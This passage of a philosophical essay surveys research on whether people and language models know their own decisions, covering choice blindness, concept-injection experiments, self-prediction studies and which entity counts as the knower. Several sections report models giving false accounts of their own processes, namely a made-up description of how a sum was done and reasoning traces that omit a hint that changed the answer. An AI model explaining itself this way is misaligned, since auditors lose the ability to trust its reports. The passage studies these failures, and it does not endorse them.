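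In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found that people can be wrong even about what they chose. Participants looked at photographs of two women, picked the more attractive face, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the explanations for real and swapped choices in measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

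This effect, called choice blindness, also shows that people can be consciously aware of a choice without being accurate about it. The participants were fully aware of having chosen a face that they had in fact turned down. They relied on the swapped photograph much as an auditor might rely on an altered log. They may still have known their choice when they made it, because the swap came afterwards. Some also mentioned features of the face they had really chosen, though they were no longer holding its photograph, so they had retained part of the original choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils as well as their behaviour, presents evidence that people may detect swaps without reporting them. Experimenters have also produced the effect with political and moral opinions, so it isn't limited to choices that hardly matter.

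Some striking examples of invented reasons come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain produced this explanation without any information about the snow. P.S. could say which pictures he had picked, but he seems to have known about the shovel only by watching his left hand, as the detective watches the shopper.

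These experiments show that people can know what they chose without knowing why. The woman with the stockings knew which pair she had picked, although she couldn't give the true causes of her choice, so knowing a decision doesn't require being able to explain it correctly. A machine that reports its purchase correctly but its reason wrongly may know as much about that decision as many people know about theirs. The experiments don't show how often people misunderstand ordinary decisions, because the researchers chose situations in which the real cause was hidden or implausible. Somebody who buys an umbrella in the rain is probably right about the reason.

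### A model guesses its own temperature

Researchers who study language models disagree about whether a report with the right cause is enough or whether the model also needs privileged access. They have debated this using the example of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the next word is chosen. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 9<sup>1/T</sup> times as likely at temperature T. It is therefore 81 times as likely at 0.5 but only about four times as likely at 1.5, so unlikely words appear much more often at the higher temperature. The user sets the temperature, and the model has no direct access to the setting.

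In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They first asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it had written the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done. They rejected the account as an imitation of what human writers say.

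When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style, which led to the answer. They were illustrating a definition, not measuring accuracy, and they say that the model sometimes got it wrong.

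*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects to Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. A correct answer would count as introspection under the definition, although the person only read a thermometer. Song and colleagues instead require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

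They also tested the elephant method on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model had to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which made 567 attempts per model. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about an imaginary creature than about an elephant.

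The second experiment used the sentences from temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Song and colleagues compared each model's judgement of its own sentence with the judgements that it and the other models made when given the sentence and a description of the request. The judgements were no more accurate than chance, and models judged their own sentences no better than other models did.

The chance result is less surprising than it sounds, because the requests for factual and crazy sentences pushed the answers in opposite directions regardless of temperature. The comparison between models is more informative. A model calculates how likely each word is, so it could in principle detect that it had written words it rated as improbable. Another model would have to rely on its own ratings, which would be a poorer guide. These models showed no sign of using that advantage. Comșa and Shanahan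 had already remarked that a model given another model's conversation would carry on as if it had taken part.

### Which standard suits a machine

Song and colleagues give a practical reason for the stronger standard. If an outsider could learn just as much from the same text, there is no point in asking the model about itself. That is a good reason for someone auditing a trading agent, but the standard seems too strong as a condition on knowledge, because the person who reads the thermometer does know that they have a fever. Likewise, a woman who checks her diary to see what she decided in March knows what she decided, even though anybody could have read the diary.

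Privileged access is also surprisingly easy for simple software to achieve. The trading program finds its limit with a single load, a better method than any the broker has. Song and colleagues anticipate such cases and suggest excluding states that are too low-level, such as the value of one neuron. That would probably exclude position 203, but then we would be using a criterion other than privileged access to decide which cases count.

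The causal standard matches ordinary knowledge better, but it needs tightening. In the Friday order, the report came from a real state of the program and still gave the wrong reason. In the elephant sentences, the temperature was linked to the answer so weakly that one word in the request could override it. The causal link has to exclude reports that are right by luck, like the time read from Russell's stopped clock. So if a machine says that it decided to buy, the report should change if only the decision changes, and stay the same if somebody merely rewords the question.

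## Tests of whether language models know their own decisions

A language model runs on the same kind of instructions as the trading program. It consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and code that does arithmetic with them. To produce one token, the processor loads the vectors for the text so far, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and stores them. It repeats this through dozens of layers until it has a score for every possible next token. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token. Special chips do thousands of these at once, but each is as simple as step 4 of the trading program, and none is about shares. If the model decides to buy fifty shares, it is as hard to say what in the machine knows about that decision as it was for the trading program.

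Researchers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. But a model has learned from so much text in which people explain their decisions that it can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model. A good test therefore has to make that general knowledge useless or compare the model with an outsider who has the same knowledge.

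### Predicting one's own answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, they showed a model the start of a number series, such as 1, 4, 6, and asked whether the next number it gave would be even or odd. In other tasks, they asked for the second character of the answer it would give, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original task in a separate conversation to check its prediction.

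At first the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on 30,000 questions of this kind. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on sets of tasks that were not in their training.

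| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without asking it anything about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

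This meets the standard of privileged access, at least against an outsider trained on thousands of the model's answers. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, computing the answer it would give and then outputting the second character. The trading program could do the same by running its comparison with line 7 disconnected and printing "I would buy". It would be right every time without representing anything about why it would buy. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For example, they could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of a reply. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about it 76.5% of the time.

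A study of grammar by Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) casts doubt on how private this kind of access is. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, normally a higher one to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical near-copy. Researchers can therefore ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical and compare its answer with the probabilities it assigns to them. Models had some advantage in reporting on themselves, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes it largely to the similarity between models. Each model is most similar to itself, and a very similar model would have done about as well.

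A second trading program with the same limit could likewise predict the first one's orders perfectly without being connected to it. So the advantage in such tests need not come from introspection. The predictions still have some value as self-knowledge, because people often predict their own decisions in the same way. Someone who is asked whether they would take a job in Leeds thinks about the job and about Leeds, not about their own mind. Their answer is usually a good guide to what they will decide, but a much poorer guide to why.

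### Habits and hidden weights

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits that nobody has described to them. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, without calling the choices risky, and then asked the models about their attitude to risk. The models tended to call themselves risk-seeking, although the training examples contained no description of the models for them to copy.

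The training may have taught the models both to gamble and to call themselves gamblers. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that one very small addition to the weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description. A single vector added to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, was also enough. If the same change makes a model gamble and call itself "risk-seeking", the self-description is accurate and has the same cause as the gambling, but the model need not have examined its gambling.

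Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more precise. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between flats. Every option had five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. The character chose the option with the higher total:

score = ω<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + ω<sub>3</sub>a<sub>3</sub> + ω<sub>4</sub>a<sub>4</sub> + ω<sub>5</sub>a<sub>5</sub>

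Each ω is the weight on a feature, and each a is the option's score on that feature. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these features. Flat A scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height, which gives 54 − 32 = 22. Flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceiling, which common sense would not predict.

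The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. They worked out the weights each model was actually using from its later choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights without making a choice, so that the models had no choices of their own to look back at. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers also trained the models on correct reports of the weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

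These weights can fairly be called reasons, since they determine which flat the model picks. A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones, and 0.75 means about 56%. The models' access to their weights is much less accurate than the trading program's perfect access to its limit, but nobody wrote code to give the models this access.

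It is less clear that the reports have the right cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be drawing on stored self-knowledge and not monitoring the choice as they make it. Fine-tuning could have left a description of Macbeth's tastes, like the trading program's fixed sentence, alongside the tastes themselves. To find out, researchers would have to change only the weights that guide the choices and see whether the reports change too.

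### A word put in from outside

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interferes with the model's internal state directly and so knows what a correct report would be. The method, called concept injection, works like this for the word "bread":

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for bread. The difference, v, is a vector for the concept of bread.
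3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into it.
4. While the model is processing the question and answering, replace its activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
5. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 performed best. At the most effective layer and injection strength, it noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it might only have been reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one, though this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

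Most trials failed, some in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not infer that state from its own output. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants fails the third condition. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own, not merely put it into words. A person thinking about bread may say "bread" without having noticed that they were thinking about it. Lindsey accepts that the experiments give only indirect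 evidence on this condition.

Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model knows its own decisions. He shows Opus 4.1 a sentence and asks which word comes to mind, then replaces its answer with an irrelevant word such as "bread". When he asks whether it meant to say that, the model normally replies that it was an accident. But if he injects the concept of bread while the model is reading the sentence, it more often accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the answer, doesn't have the same effect.

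The model's reply therefore depends on a trace of what it had been about to say, as well as on the text. People in the choice-blindness experiments usually accepted the swapped photograph, but the model usually rejects the swapped word unless the experimenters alter the trace too. This seems the best evidence in any of these studies that a model's report of its own choice can draw on the state that led to the choice. It isn't evidence that the model knows its reasons, since it made up the reason it gives for "bread".

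### Apples

Several groups repeated concept injection in 2026 on models whose weights anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that detect injected concepts. The table gives the rates in the most effective layers, except for Gemma3-27B, which was tested at one fixed layer with a fairly weak injection.

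| Study | Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B without its tendency to refuse | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

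The last row shows the results after removing a direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse requests. Training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, which hid much of what it could detect.

Models detect an injected concept much more often than they correctly name it, and their wrong answers suggest why. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of these cases it said "apple". If it had been reading the injected concept poorly, its mistakes should have been close to the right answer, such as "viola" for "cello". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something is going on in their minds and make up the rest.

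Models do not reliably detect even the presence of an injection. In a setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Those rates were lower than its detection rate, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real in some layers. In other layers, Qwen said yes just as often when they asked about a different model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that adding a document about introspection to the prompt lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, though the same document helped a Qwen model.

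*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma to two groups of internal features. One group responds to disturbances of many kinds. The other promotes the answer "no" and becomes less active when the first responds. Before its later training, the model lacked this arrangement and claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers, which was not intended to teach introspection.

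### Is an alarm a kind of self-knowledge?

Singh and colleagues doubt that these models are detecting interference with their activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the text, both models still failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd.

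Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, because only Anthropic can change those models' activations. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence exactly and, when asked a different question, name a word he had injected while it was reading. So it can distinguish the text it reads from an injected concept, although he didn't ask it to identify the source of a disturbance.

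Singh and colleagues also argue that a model could pass every test of this kind without knowing anything about its own states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would be accurate, and the altered activations would cause its report. They require a second-order state for introspection in a strong sense, meaning a state that represents another of the model's states. They compare this with reflective programs, such as those written in Smith's 3-Lisp.

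That demand is reasonable, but the alarm rule is not as empty as they suggest, because it carries reliable information about the machine that contains it, much as a shiver can be a sign of fever. However, the rule isn't connected to the rest of what the machine does, and by Sartwell's standard for belief, one isolated sentence isn't a belief about anything. A model that noticed an injection, gave less weight to its next conclusion and later remembered why would be a much better candidate for having a belief. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a step in that direction by reporting that models process information about an injection, and regulate whether to express it, before they answer.

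In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how hard the task is. They showed versions of OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier outside the model, to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

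| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model's state contained the information, but the model could not use it. It already came close to knowing which sentence was different in the external sense that Halpern and Moses defined, but it gained algorithmic knowledge, which requires a working procedure, only later. Even before any training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed here by picking up a trace close to the surface, which is little evidence of whether it could explain its reasoning. The model's score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they added the vector at a slightly later layer.

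### Changing a state without changing the words

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can control a hidden state, using a strict definition of privileged access that they developed from the work of Song and colleagues. A model has such access to a quantity if two things are true:

1. An observer who sees only the text going in and out cannot reliably work the quantity out.
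2. The model can, because its internal states encode the quantity.

The experiment copies a method from neuroscience in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on their brain activity. The model repeats one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition it receives a score from 0 to 100, and its only instruction is to raise the score. A probe computes the score from the activations, for instance from how positive the model's internal state for the sentence seems to be. In one condition a more positive state scores higher, in another a more negative state does, and in a third the scores are random. Because the sentence never changes, the model can't raise its score by writing something more cheerful.

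For one set of film-review sentences, the probe's reading drifted upwards in all three conditions, even when a negative state earned the higher score. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three sets of sentences, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. All the differences were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from the film reviews.

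An earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could monitor and control such states. But in that study the model could tell from the examples what sort of sentence would score well. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in the monitoring half of the study, where a classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. The stricter test removes this weakness, but failing it is only weak evidence against self-knowledge, since a woman can know that she has decided to buy a railway share without knowing how to move a dial connected to her brain.

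### A sum and a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers and found that the model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total from rough values, giving about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

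When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, the model describes the method taught in school: 6 plus 9 is 15, write down 5 and carry 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. That method works, but the model didn't use it, so the explanation is false as a report of its own process. The model may instead be explaining how to show that the answer is 95, as people sometimes do. An engineer who relied on the explanation to predict the model's mistakes would look for forgotten carries instead of bad estimates.

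A model's explanation can also omit what caused its answer, and this failure matters more to anyone who has to audit a decision. Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers can plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. *Latent Introspection* summarizes a study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), which found that when similar biasing features changed models' answers, the models made up other explanations. A trading agent could likewise buy because of a tip in its messages while its trace discusses the company's earnings.

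The two failures probably have different causes. The two paths the model uses for addition are in its activations, and nothing in training required it to describe them. The hint is written in the prompt, so the model can certainly read it, but a trace can help the model reach an answer, or simply look reasonable, without listing everything that affected the answer.

In both cases a familiar and plausible explanation was available, and the model gave it. No such explanation was available for Macbeth's random preferences about flats, and the models' reports of those preferences were moderately accurate. This pattern fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. If the same is true of models, their explanations will be least trustworthy when they sound most natural. This is still a guess, because the experiments used different models and were not designed to be compared.

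### What a defender of the observer view can accept

These experiments show that some but not all reports depend on the internal states they describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That is a fair summary, though many of the results come from models of 2024 and 2025. The successes give some support to the process view, because a running process whose reports follow its own states is a better candidate for a knower than one that only repeats what people say about themselves. They also support the ascription view, since saying that Opus 4.1 "knew it hadn't meant to say bread" predicts what it will do when someone tampers with the trace.

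Searle could accept all of these results and still deny that the models know their own decisions. Suppose somebody slips an extra sheet into the papers of the man in the Chinese room. His rules tell him to check for extra sheets and, if he finds one, to hand out certain marks, which people outside read as "I detect an injected thought." The report is accurate, the extra sheet caused it, and it doesn't depend on anything the man has already handed out, yet he has no idea that he has reported anything. More elaborate rules could let him pass the other tests.

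This reply is principled, because Searle had already granted in 1980 that a machine could give perfect answers, and even that water pipes could simulate a brain. He claimed that no such arrangement of causes is enough for meaning, and an experiment that reveals another one does not contradict that claim.

But it does mean that this kind of test can't support or refute the claim. A defender of the observer view can't cite the machine's incorrect explanation of how it added 36 and 59 as evidence that it knows nothing, since a correct explanation would have made no difference. Poor results from the next generation of models wouldn't support the view either.

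The view could in principle be tested if somebody discovered the causal powers to which Searle attributed understanding, because engineers could then check whether a computer had them. Until then, the case for the view depends on the arguments about symbols and meaning, which no detection rate can replace or refute.

Some sceptics make a different claim, that whatever a model says about itself only echoes human writing and has no connection to what is happening inside it. Experiments can test this because it is a claim about causes. It holds when a model reports using the school method of addition, but it is false for the overwritten word, where changing an earlier internal state changed whether the model said it had meant the answer.

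## Which thing would be the knower: chip, program, character or firm

If a computer knows its own decisions, something in it or around it must be the knower. The comparison with neurons shows only that the knower need not be a single instruction. It could still be the chip, the program, the character or the firm, and these would not all know the same things.

### Five candidates for one purchase

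The trading program now records its order in position 202 and its limit in position 203. At least five things could be the one that knows about the purchase.

| Candidate | Reason to choose it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | It does the physical work | It keeps no trace of the order if the process moves to another machine |
| Program text | It contains the rule | It is the same whether or not there was an order |
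| Process | It holds the price and the record of the order | These are about shares only because of things outside it |
| Process with its exchange connection | It includes what makes the 98 a price | It counts a cable as part of the knower |
| Firm | It owns the shares and employs the programmer | Nobody there may notice the order until the next day |

An operator can pause the process, copy its memory and registers to another machine, and restart it there. The process still has a 1 in position 202, so it won't order again. By then the old chip may be running a payroll program. The chip therefore seems a poor candidate for the knower, although the process can't run without one. The program text is no better, since it contains no record of the order.

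The exchange connection is a harder case, since the number 98 is a price partly because of the cable. But knowledge can depend on things outside the knower. A woman may know the price of a railway share only because her newspaper printed it, and the newspaper isn't part of her. Likewise, the cable can help explain how the process knows the price without being part of the knower.

The firm and the process could both know about the purchase, but they would know different things. At 10:32 the process has a record of the order, and nobody at the firm has looked at the log. The programmer knows why the limit is 100, but the process has no record of the reason. The question "Who knew about the purchase?" may therefore need two answers.

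### One set of weights, two opposite trades

For a language model, the candidates also include its weights, a single running conversation and the character the model plays. Suppose a brokerage runs two agents on the same weights. In conversation A, the client wants a steady income, and the agent buys fifty railway shares at 98. In conversation B, the client needs cash for a house, and the agent sells fifty of the same shares at 98. The exchange matches the two orders. If both clients ask "What did you just do?", the correct answer in A is that the agent bought the shares, and in B that it sold them.

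| Candidate | How many there are | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One | To buy and to sell |
| Hardware | One or more, depending on which machines did the work | Possibly both |
| Running conversation | Two | A to buy, B to sell |
| Character | One or two, depending on how one counts | Both, or one each |
| Brokerage | One | Both, for different clients |

The weights are the same before and after the trades, so they contain no record of either. They also don't determine what the agent will do. If the model gives "buy" a probability of 80% and "sell" 20%, a second run of conversation A might end in a sale. So whatever knows that the agent bought in conversation A must include something that happened in that conversation. The weights can still hold more lasting facts, such as the preferences about flats that GPT-4o could partly report. A model's preferences might therefore belong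 to its weights, and each decision to the conversation in which it was made.

Characters are harder to count. If both agents are instructed to be a cautious broker called Ada, they are one character if we count by description and two if we count by what each has done. A single conversation can also contain two characters. A client could ask the model to play an optimist and a pessimist, each with its own account, who might trade with each other.

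### Threads and roles

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use language models are talking to at least a "quasi-agent", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether this agent has a genuine mind. In his view, it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. He compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which surgery separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home. One body then has two streams of memory, much as one set of weights can produce two separate conversations.

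*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the views Chalmers considers about what the individual is. On the physical instance view, it is a particular piece of hardware that runs the model for a time. But different machines may handle different messages, so a client could deal with several individuals in one conversation. On the virtual instance view, the individual is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. This works until the provider switches the conversation to another model, such as from a standard model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread view, on which the individual is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance view even when the model changes.

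Suppose the agent in A buys the shares and a different model answers the client's next message. The new model can read in the conversation that "I" bought fifty shares, but it can't use the old model's activations. On the thread view, the same individual remembers its purchase, while on the virtual instance view, a new individual is reading another individual's record. The thread seems a reasonable choice of knower if knowing a decision only takes an accurate record, but the virtual instance is the better one if it takes access to the state that produced the decision, as in the experiment with the overwritten word "bread".

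Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the more interesting problem, which for Congdon includes what an LLM interlocutor experiences. The complaint is fair about minds in general, but working out which of two agents bought the shares requires the mechanics.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Murray Shanahan (who also worked on the elephant experiment), McDonell and Reynolds (2023), distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator combines the trained model, the procedure that picks one token after another, and an interface for the user. The simulacra are the huge range of characters it can produce, which exist only when it runs. The simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". A character can play the part of something with full agency, but the paper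 concludes that "it is role-play all the way down".

On this account the simulator didn't decide to buy anything. But role play doesn't fit the purchase very well. An actor who plays a broker and shouts "Buy!" on stage buys nothing, whereas the agent's order makes fifty shares change hands. The agent can also be wrong about what it did, while a novelist can't be wrong about the plot of her own novel. If the agent says it bought forty shares, the exchange's records will show otherwise. The purchase is real, even if the agent only plays at wanting it and knowing about it.

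In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan considers what "I" might refer to when a language model uses it. It could be the underlying model, all the copies running at that moment, or only the copy serving the user. It could also be the model together with the saved state of one conversation, which would still exist while the user was away. He thinks the word can refer to something even if nothing there is conscious. The two opposite trades help narrow the choice. If "I" meant the underlying model or all the running copies, agent B would be wrong to say "I didn't buy any shares." The statement is correct if "I" means the model with the saved state of conversation B.

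*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character has a mind if it shows real psychological patterns that let people predict its behaviour accurately, much as Dennett argues about belief. On this view, the language model only runs the simulation and has no mind itself, so the character can survive a change of model. The character also differs from one in a finished novel because it can correct a user who has misjudged it.

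This seems right about what the client gets to know, which is Ada's caution rather than a list of weights. But the agent avoids buying twice because the conversation contains a record of the order, not because the agent is cautious. So the running conversation is usually the best candidate for what knows a decision, and the character is a description of how the conversation behaves. The optimist and the pessimist are an exception, because the same conversation made both trades, while each character made only one.

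### Only the whole animal

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would reject all these candidates. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they accused brain scientists of a "mereological fallacy", which is attributing to part of an animal something that makes sense only of the whole animal (Balderas Rosas, 2014, *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*). By this standard, the Churchlands made the same mistake when they wrote that a whole brain understands English.

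Bennett and Hacker therefore accept the premise of the neuron argument and extend it by denying knowledge to the whole brain as well. They reject the idea that a running process might know things in the same way, because a process isn't a living creature. In *The Mereological Fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2026) think the right question is what must be true of an animal for it to have a mind, and answer that it needs various abilities to know, think and will that are distinctive of animals with language. A person isn't just the top level of a system whose lower levels are neurons, so finding the top level of a computer doesn't reveal a knower.

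In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) say they aim to clarify the concepts that scientists use, not to replace one theory with another. On their view, saying that a brain knows something is nonsensical rather than false. If the same is true of a process, no experiment could show whether it knows its decisions.

Dennett replied in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007) that scientists can usefully apply the intentional stance to parts of a brain, as long as they credit smaller parts with simpler abilities. As his title suggests, he thought that a claim about which sentences make sense is a claim about how people speak, and so needs evidence about speakers. *The Nonsense View*, a later discussion of the dispute, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism don't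 endorse it.

Dennett's reply is convincing about brain science, where describing what a part of the brain "detects" often leads to a good experiment. It matters less for the trading agent, because the question is whether a whole system that isn't alive can know something. A machine might have some of the abilities that Smit and Hacker list without being an animal. To exclude such a machine, they need a reason why those abilities count only in a living thing. They could borrow one from Bishop and Nasuto, who argue that nothing matters to a machine that doesn't maintain itself. But that is a theory about meaning, and people can dispute it without misusing the word "know".

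People also say that a firm knew about a fault or a fraud, although a firm isn't an animal. Bennett and Hacker could answer that this is a way of talking about the people in the firm. Courts have to decide which of those people's knowledge counts as the firm's.

### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes 13 trades that two sets of trading software made on 19 April 2017, at prices no human trader would have expected. B2C2, a trading company, sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin on an exchange run by the company Quoine. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, but B2C2's software sold at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times as much. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin.

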